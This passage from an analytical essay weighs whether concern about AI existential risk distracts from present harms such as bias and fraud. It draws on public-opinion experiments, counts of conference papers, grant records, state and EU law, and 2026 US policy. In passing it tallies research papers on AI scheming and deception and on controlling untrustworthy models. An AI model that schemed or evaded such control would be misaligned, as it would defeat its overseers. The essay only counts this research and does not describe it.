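By the time Swoboda and colleagues published the journal version in November 2025, some of the political examples had changed. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office that January. The order still shows that one administration could deal with both kinds of risk in one document, but it no longer protects anyone from bias or fraud.

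The veto no longer reflects California's approach, because the state has since begun to legislate on catastrophic risk while continuing to legislate on present harms. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Two weeks later, he signed a law on companion chatbots after reports of harm to teenagers. In 2025, a federal judge struck down two of the deepfake laws, both of which dealt with elections.

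These changes remove the easiest evidence that politicians ignore catastrophic risk, but they don't supply the missing evidence that concern about it distracts from present harms. The judge objected to the deepfake laws because of free speech and the legal immunity of online platforms, and Trump revoked Biden's safety-testing requirements along with the provisions on discrimination.

### Price on icebergs and O-rings

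The philosopher Huw Price gave *Nature* a different answer in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency room, for instance, admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, whereas engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors made a similar mistake by dismissing the warnings of leading AI scientists when they lacked the expertise to show that the warnings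 were wrong. He and a historian had made the case earlier in Price and Connelly (2023), *Nature and the Machines*. Price used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he too has a connection to one side.

He uses commercial aviation to suggest a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could kill everyone. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million ends in a serious accident. Even at that level of risk, the expected loss from AI would be 800 lives, one ten-millionth of eight billion people.

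The comparison uses a risk of one in ten million per flight but doesn't specify whether the AI risk is per release or per year. If developers released 1,000 powerful systems a year and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone, the yearly risk would be about one in 10,000, a thousand times the figure he started from. His point still holds, because a yearly limit would only make the standard for each release stricter.

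A familiar objection to such reasoning, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by threatening a big enough disaster. Price replies that experts' probability estimates for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Those estimates are judgments rather than measured frequencies, but the same was true of the warnings about Challenger.

Price's principle is a good answer to the claim that existential risk deserves no attention, but a weaker answer to the distraction objection, because it sets a minimum for taking a risk seriously without limiting how much money should go to it. An emergency room that admits every patient with chest pain must still decide how many beds to give them, and if it gives them all the beds, someone with a broken leg will have to wait. Price accepts that time and money are finite and that "choices need to be made". He thinks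 this favours joint work on both kinds of risk, and he calls the quarrel between the two sides an unnecessary distraction in itself.

### The view that worries about AI reinforce each other

If d is negative, the two sides are unintentionally helping each other. Swoboda and colleagues find this plausible because extinction could happen in many ways, so people who worry about it have reason to examine many kinds of AI failure. Someone who first hears of AI as a threat to humanity may also be more willing to believe that AI makes unfair loan decisions.

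People concerned with present harms and people concerned with existential risk appear to share some policy interests. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter asking for three US policies to address both current and future harms. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement on AI harms in 2023. Another signatory, Alondra Nelson, pointed to a working group of experts from different disciplines who agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction, which would remove part of the conflict.

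Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the AI Snake Oil article, once made the distraction argument but now says he was wrong. Critics feared a shift in individuals' opinions and competition between the groups that lobby governments. Narayanan treats these as separate effects and thinks neither has happened as they feared. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's campaigns since Biden's executive order, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

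Joint statements are easy to sign because they don't require signatories to spend money or rank their priorities. Two groups can agree that present harms and existential risk are both urgent and still disagree about how much funding each should get.

### A claim about priorities

Even if talk of existential risk mostly doesn't draw attention away from present harms, some trade-offs between the two remain. Swoboda and colleagues point out that cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data may be a sensible priority for reducing present harms but do little against a system that escapes control. Engineers who spend a year cleaning data can't spend that year working on how to keep such a system under control.

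A critic can argue that present harms should come first when resources are scarce without claiming that existential risk distracts from them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* comes close to this position. It argues that preventing known, massive suffering should be the foremost concern, and that researchers can reduce existential risk along the way without making it a global priority. This argument relies on the view that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. Jecker and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, do not rely on that view. They object that headline-grabbing existential risk diverts attention, but still want ethicists to take it seriously alongside other urgent concerns, with particular care for groups that have suffered discrimination.

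The claim that present harms should come first can be right even if the existential risk is real. Suppose a government can spend £10 million either on research into loss of control or on replacing a faulty hospital triage program, which would save 50 lives. If the research lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it saves 8 lives on average, counting only people alive now, and the hospital should get the money. If it lowers the chance by one in 100 million, it saves 80, and the research should get the money. The existential risk is the same size in both cases, but the £10 million reduces it by different amounts, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that reduction.

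Two people who agree on every probability could still divide the £10 million differently because their values differ. Anyone who counts the billions of people who might live in future will find even the smaller reduction worth far more than 50 lives. Bristow and colleagues describe AI safety research as mainly utilitarian in this sense, while AI ethics researchers tend to give more weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

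The priority claim depends on both kinds of work sharing a limited budget. If a regulator has 20 inspectors checking hiring software and moves five of them to frontier models, it has cut its staff for hiring software by a quarter, and applicants whom the software wrongly rejects have good reason to complain. If the legislature instead pays for five new inspectors to work on frontier models, those applicants lose nothing, unless the new inspectors would otherwise have been assigned to hiring software.

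## What measurements show about attention, research and regulation

Nobody can observe how many inspectors would be checking hiring software today if people had never worried about extinction. Every test of the distraction objection has this problem, and it helps to distinguish three things the evidence might show.

- *Displacement:* there is less work on present harms than there would have been without the concern about existential risk.
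- *Difference:* the two kinds of work have unequal budgets or unlike methods, but neither has affected the other.
- *Joint growth:* both kinds of work expand.

When attention to existential risk and attention to present harms both grow, it is less likely that the first is displacing the second, but the growth can also hide displacement. If papers on present harms rose from 100 to 150 a year but would have reached 170 without competition from existential risk, there would still be 20 fewer papers a year because of it. An experiment can avoid this problem by warning some people about extinction but not others. This is feasible for studying public opinion, but for research, funding and law, there are only trends and comparisons.

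### Three experiments on public opinion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

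Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential risks from AI, one about immediate risks, and one about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style was the same across groups. Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

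The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on these ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
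| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, three or four of those would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted p-values set a stricter test than the raw ones.

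The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In February they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harms, which is the opposite of what the distraction objection predicts. The effect on immediate harms was smaller in June and could have been due to chance.

Only the May result for impact suggested distraction. Its p-value of 0.051 just missed the threshold for significance, but that is practically the same as 0.049, so it would be wrong to ignore the result. It also fits one version of the objection, that talk of extinction changes what counts as serious. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might give biased hiring software a lower score for impact. But the fall in impact scores did not reappear in the June experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen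 at random. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small effect even if it were real.

The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its result, which was no consistent evidence of distraction. In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

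The experiments have several limits. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and all lived in the United States or Britain. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender but not for everything else. People in Kenya or the Philippines, where data labelling is a familiar job, might start with different worries and react differently to the same headlines. Each participant also read only five headlines, once. By 2024 many people in the control group had presumably already heard of the extinction statement, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more exposure rather than years of it.

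The experiments mainly measured opinions, and their results are mostly evidence against the claim that existential risk distracts individuals from present harms. But a minister may keep worrying about biased software and still give the whole budget to another problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its review of the experiments, which leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulation.

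### Searches, followers and the news

Public debate could shift even if private opinions did not. Warnings about extinction suddenly became common in spring 2023, so some figures from that year are an early test of this.

After that spring, people searched Google for AI ethics researchers and organisations about as often as before, or more often. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. On Twitter, critics such as Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained followers faster than before. The public does not appear to have lost interest in present harms.

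Interest in AI in general was also rising, however, which could hide a loss of interest in other topics. One way to allow for this is to hold general interest in AI constant when comparing searches about existential risk with searches about other topics. In data going back to January 2022, ten of 14 topics showed no clear relationship. Searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose with searches about existential risk, while searches for "AI ethics" and for copyright fell. The fall for copyright was larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in searches about existential risk. These relationships can be read as cause and effect only if nothing else moved both kinds of search. A large copyright lawsuit that coincided with a change in searches about existential risk would break that assumption.

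Discussion of existential risk most visibly displaces discussion of present harms when time is fixed. The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 had four roundtables on risks, and three were about subjects related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that other international processes and national governments could deal with such harms better. They may be right, but a fourth roundtable on frontier risks would have left no room for those harms.

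Existential risk was getting much more attention by 2026. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a debate about slowing down frontier AI dominated American technology policy that month. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic, with a warning about existential risk, went viral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models.

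In the midterm elections five weeks later, AI and data centres were a factor for more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) treat this result as a mandate for lawmakers to address AI policy. Complaints about data centres are usually about electricity bills and water, which are present harms. Because the poll combines AI and data centres, it can't show how many voters were thinking of extinction and how many of their bills. It does suggest that both kinds of worry were growing at once, whereas if public attention were fixed, other concerns about AI would have lost ground. A proper test for displacement would need counts of articles or speeches over several years.

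### What the main AI conferences publish

Research offers better numbers, because conferences keep complete records of the papers they accept. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing, and three ethics and society. An AI model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability, or other machine learning. A second pass with a more detailed prompt removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

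The number of AI safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when it passed the number of AI ethics papers.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Everything else | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |

Between those two years, safety's share rose by about 5.9 percentage points and ethics' share by about 1.4, while everything else, such as work on making models faster or more accurate, lost 7.3. The growth in both shares counts against the simplest version of the objection, in which each new safety paper replaces an ethics paper.

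At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, however, the share of papers on ethics had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety. The proportion of ethics papers that appeared at specialist ethics conferences also fell, from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, so a move to those conferences doesn't explain the decline. Safety research may therefore have displaced some ethics research at the large technical conferences. Reviewers might prefer safety papers, or students who care about the effects of AI might now choose safety topics. Counts of accepted papers can't separate these explanations from the simpler one that safety research grew faster.

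### Whose harms the papers mention

Silva and Oduro focus more on what each of the two fields treats as harm than on the fields' size. They start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West mistakes one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, for humanity as a whole. They reason that if AI safety makes the same mistake, it will count harm to people like him as catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere bias. They state three expectations and what results would contradict each.

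Harm to people or social groups appears in 77.8% of ethics abstracts and 11.3% of safety abstracts. Safety papers use words such as "jailbreak" and "outputs" to describe what a model does, while ethics papers describe who is affected. About 1% of safety papers use evidence from human participants, compared with nearly 10% of ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract, and only eight mention race.

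Two of the coding rules account for part of this contrast. The model did not count catastrophic risk as harm to people unless the abstract also mentioned another harm, so a paper about preventing a pandemic that could kill millions might be coded as mentioning no harm to people. Papers on social bias in language models were classed as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem for frontier models. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this second rule makes some of their result "partly true by construction".

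For that reason they also used a measure that does not depend on the classes. They checked which vocabulary the abstracts of all 254 papers that focus on race used for the racial harm. Only three used the language of safety, alone or together with that of ethics. Some of the other papers found that safety measures themselves cause harm. For instance, alignment training and toxic-language filters can work badly for speakers of African American English. Researchers described even these failures as matters of ethics.

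This is good evidence for one part of the distraction objection, the worry about what counts as a safety problem, but it is evidence of a difference rather than of displacement. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from about 0.24% to 0.34% of all papers accepted at the conferences.

### Why only 28 papers count as catastrophic risk

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro conclude that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) are about catastrophic risk. Almost three quarters are about interpretability (trying to explain what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training.

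The 28 papers counted as catastrophic risk consist of 14 on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 on controlling a model that may be untrustworthy, and 1 on biological risk. The count depends on each paper's main topic, not the researcher's motive. If a researcher developed a way to train models to accept correction because they feared people would lose control of AI, the paper would probably go under alignment training, with 397 others, and would not count as catastrophic risk. Another 113 papers are about scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise systems that are better than they are at a task. If concern about losing control motivated even half of those 113, including them would triple the total.

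The count also misses much of the relevant work because Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. Companies and government institutes often publish their tests for dangerous capabilities in their own reports. So 28 is a sound count of conference papers whose main topic is one of those four topics, but it is far too low as an estimate of how much research is motivated by catastrophic risk.

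The figure of 28 papers in six years weakens the claim that fear of extinction has taken over AI research, because so few papers can't have displaced much other work. Red-teaming a chatbot so that it refuses to help a fraudster also addresses a present harm, however the conference classifies it. But the figure is a problem for safety researchers too, because a field that seeks support on the grounds of catastrophic risk should be able to show that its best-known publications reduce that risk.

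### What an AI model's labels can show

An AI model can classify 69,290 papers using one set of definitions, which no team of people could do in a reasonable time. The trend is fairly trustworthy because the definitions are the same for every year, and because the growth in safety research is too large for a modest error rate to explain.

Individual labels are less certain. A second model, from another company, also labelled a sample of the papers. With the sample weighted to match the whole collection, the two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. They agreed for only 85% on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to stay in. One of the researchers then checked 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96. This check would have missed papers that both models mislabelled in the same way.

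Definitions matter even more than mistakes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classified papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability. Under Silva and Oduro's definitions, 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as ethics still counted as ethics, but only 27% of those they classified as safety still counted as safety. Silva and Oduro classified most of the rest as reliability or other machine learning.

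Labels based on abstracts also can't show researchers' motives, because researchers write abstracts to persuade reviewers. The labels also can't show what safety researchers would have studied if the field had not existed. Finding that out would require following individual researchers over time to see how many moved from ethics to safety, or chose between the two at the start of their careers.

### Who writes papers with whom

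Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration within and between the AI safety and AI ethics camps. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. In the resulting network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp.

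They also measured how often chains of co-authors linked the two camps. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been distributed at random over the same network, which indicates a real but moderate separation.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection between the camps is fragile is less secure. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure is still 52.9% with random labels. A few prolific authors connect most people in any network like this, so the high concentration is mostly not specific to safety and ethics. Their own classification also puts 51% of authors with at least two papers in a mixed category, although a few keywords from the other field are enough to qualify.

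The co-authorship network is evidence that safety and ethics researchers form different groups. They rarely write together but may still read each other's work, which co-authorship would not show. Separation could protect ethics research if safety mostly recruits people who would never have worked on ethics. It could also make displacement harder to notice, because few people would see hiring in both fields. Roytburg and Miller mention the distraction objection as one possible cause of the split but deliberately don't try to decide whether it is correct.

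### Grants for work on present harms

The first grants after the extinction statement show no sign that funders were moving money away from work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, on the opening day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on work focused on present harms, but gave no timetable.

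These grants rule out an immediate collapse in funding but not a slower decline, because foundations can take months to approve a grant and longer to change their priorities. The grants also come from funders with a long-standing interest in social justice, who were the least likely to switch to existential risk. Grants from a government research council or a newly rich technology investor would be a harder test of whether existential risk draws money away from present harms. The evidence therefore shows that funding for both grew, but only for the first few months.

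### What triggers action inside companies

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that commits the company to act if a model becomes dangerous enough. For example, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, the company must add specified safeguards before going further.

Silva and Oduro describe how these frameworks have converged on a short list of dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most of the frameworks have no equivalent trigger for discrimination. A company could find that its model treats Black users worse in housing or employment, and its framework would not require it to respond.

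Two company frameworks are exceptions because they cover discrimination. The chip company Nvidia lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" as grounds for mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. These exceptions counter the most natural defence of the other frameworks, that bias can't be written as a threshold. Discrimination doesn't appear suddenly when a model reaches a certain level of ability, but a company can still decide how much of it requires a review.

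A company whose framework has no trigger for bias may still address bias through another team under another policy. To show displacement, a critic would need evidence that companies cut work on bias when they adopted the frameworks, or that they would have adopted broader ones if they had not been worried about extinction. Silva and Oduro document only a difference in what the frameworks cover. That difference could become more important, however, because some states now require frontier developers to have a safety framework, which could give a narrow choice of dangers the force of law.

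### What American states have passed

Few of the AI laws that states are passing are about frontier models, which is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if existential risk were using up legislators' time.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies' use or development of AI. Bills on AI safety made up 5.4% and bills on frontier or foundation models 2.9%, compared with 11.7% for automated decisions in high-risk areas, 9.6% for employment and 8.8% for health. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 state laws and one federal law from 2023 to 2025 that affect AI companies. The federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, addresses a present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

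The pattern continued in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, using a much wider definition than the Future of Privacy Forum. Fourteen were about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. States also passed 28 laws on data centres, many of them to protect households from higher electricity bills or control water use.

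Laws on frontier models have spread slowly by comparison. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists only one more state, Illinois. The Illinois law requires independent audits of certain large developers, according to the trade association CCIA (2026). Connecticut adopted only one part of the California and New York model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

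California has done the most on both existential risk and present harms. In the same 2026 session, its legislature passed bills on chatbots, independent audits, health care and employment. One would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the first state ban of its kind. The governor had not yet decided on the bill in mid-September, but its passage shows that the legislature still had time for present harms.

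Counting laws can mislead, because one broad law against discrimination may protect more people than a dozen laws requiring notices that a chatbot isn't human. Critics can point to a loss of such broad protection. In 2024 Colorado passed a law meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination when AI is used in consequential decisions. No state passed a similar stand-alone law in 2025, and in 2026 Colorado severely cut back its own. Brennen calls the result a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection".

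Broad protection against bias collapsed in the same two years that three states passed frontier laws. The known causes are industry and federal opposition, although the timing also fits displacement. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups opposed broad laws because they feared harm to innovation and American competitiveness. The federal government added pressure in December 2025, when President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. His order exempted rules on child safety and data centres, and states were very active on both in 2026, though Brennen cautions that those subjects would have attracted attention anyway. None of this opposition came from people worried about extinction, and the Trump administration opposed state frontier laws too.

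On the whole, state laws on both existential risk and present harms have grown in number, but there has been a serious loss in one area for reasons that seem to have little to do with existential risk.

### Bargains in Washington and delays in Brussels

Displacement is more plausible when legislators put both kinds of rule into one deal. In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A critic could fairly describe this as giving up other people's protection in return for frontier safety.

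House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). People worried about catastrophe also had their own reasons to oppose a freeze on state laws about AI development, since it would threaten California's and New York's laws on frontier AI. Technology companies have long wanted uniform national rules, and CCIA was still asking for them in December. The draft shows how a trade-off could happen, but it was only a proposal.

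Events in September 2026 then showed that attention achieves little by itself. Existential risk dominated the debate, but Republican senators still blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. The heads of the leading companies did sign a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. Since so much concern about extinction did not lead to a binding federal law on that risk, it is hard to blame that concern for the lack of federal laws on bias.

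The European Union gives the critics better evidence. Its AI Act contains strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator, gives December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, and high-risk AI built into products has until August 2028. Job applicants will therefore wait 16 months longer for protection. The duties of companies that make general-purpose models, which include managing severe risks from the most capable ones, stayed on their original schedule, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

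The EU's stated reasons for delaying the high-risk rules concern the burden on business, and nothing in them suggests that existential risk was the cause. According to Danish Standards' *Digital omnibus for AI approved*, part of the reasoning was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply, and these were not ready. In the same package, lawmakers also acted on present harms by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the changes give companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The delay still harms people whom high-risk systems treat unfairly.

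## How existential framing can narrow the circle of those who decide

Contrary to the assumption behind the inclusion argument, some people who fear an AI catastrophe want fewer countries involved in preventing it. If a technology could kill everyone, a government can argue for keeping its details secret, stopping its spread to more countries, and leaving decisions to the few states and companies that understand it.

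Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one manifesto from each of three camps in the AI debate. The manifesto for the existential-risk camp comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity. They conclude that this camp favours centralised control led by experts, which sidelines democratic debate. But they also report that MIRI wants an international response that halts or strictly regulates AI development, and that it complains the laboratories aren't taking the problem seriously. Fear of extinction led MIRI to want strict control, but not by the companies.

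### How a threat becomes an emergency

Political scientists use the word securitisation for the process by which an issue leaves ordinary politics and becomes an emergency. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They study what people achieve by calling something a threat, so the theory applies to real dangers as well as imaginary ones. In outline, the process has four steps:

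1. Someone with authority, such as a president or a famous scientist, declares that something valuable may not survive.
2. The speaker argues that ordinary procedures are too slow, often because a point of no return is close.
3. An audience that matters, such as voters or legislators, accepts the claim.
4. The government breaks rules that would normally bind it, for example by keeping information secret or skipping consultation.

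If the audience doesn't accept the claim, the speaker has only made what the theory calls a securitising move. "Existential" has a broader meaning in the theory than in the AI debate, covering threats to a state, an economy or a way of life as well as to humanity. Buzan and his co-authors generally prefer to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about them and courts can review decisions.

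Other countries look like suspects when a speaker says the nation is under threat, but like partners when the speaker says humanity is. The United States treated the atomic bomb in both ways in 1946. In June it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority, but the Soviet Union opposed it. The law that the United States adopted in August did take effect, and it cut off nuclear secrets even from Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

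A similar division appeared early in the AI debate. Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, complained that "Doomsayers", who fear a rogue AI, and "Warriors", who see AI as a matter of national security, dominated discussion of global rules. Both groups can support the same measure, such as keeping powerful models out of other countries, so we can't tell from the measure alone which fear led to it.

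### American access to models before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the federal government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

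The director of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks. Foreign governments and the public have no part in it.

This looks like securitisation, but the order's stated reasons have little to do with existential risk: defence against hackers, protection of American technology from theft, and "our global AI dominance". The order doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. It also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, which addresses a present harm. The threat it describes is to the United States, and it fits the Warriors' reasoning much better than the Doomsayers'.

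The order is also a mild emergency measure, since it rules out mandatory licensing. But a developer may be less free to refuse than "voluntary" implies, because the government controls its exports.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could teach people how to hack. The order lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers where appropriate, but it doesn't mention sharing them with other governments. A 30-day period would leave time to consult a testing institute in another country.

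### The companies' standards body

The leading American laboratories are planning their own AI standards body, based on the industry-funded testing organisation that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits.

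By late September the three companies had tentatively named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority is expected to set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet announced what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

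Of the American measures of 2026, this one has the strongest link to fear of catastrophe. Two researchers had just left Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warning that AI might kill everyone, and the companies present the body as a response to danger. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them. As a smaller competitor, Cohere has a commercial reason to complain, but the complaint may still be right, because rivals who set the tests can make them expensive to pass.

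Fear of catastrophe doesn't explain why the body would have no government oversight, however. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites unnamed sources who say the companies originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. If the sources are right, worry about AI helped to create the body, but it stayed in private hands because of resistance within the government.

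The lack of a public supervisor is a major difference from the companies' model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must also join. An AI body without these features would have much less power to discipline its founders.

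### The White House commitment of 29 September

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) describes its main steps. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. All of this is voluntary, and the companies were already doing some of it or had promised to. The text leaves open making the steps law later.

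Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and on the day of the signing he promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Securitisation theory would lead us to expect nearly the reverse, a president who declared a threat to survival and claimed special powers to meet it.

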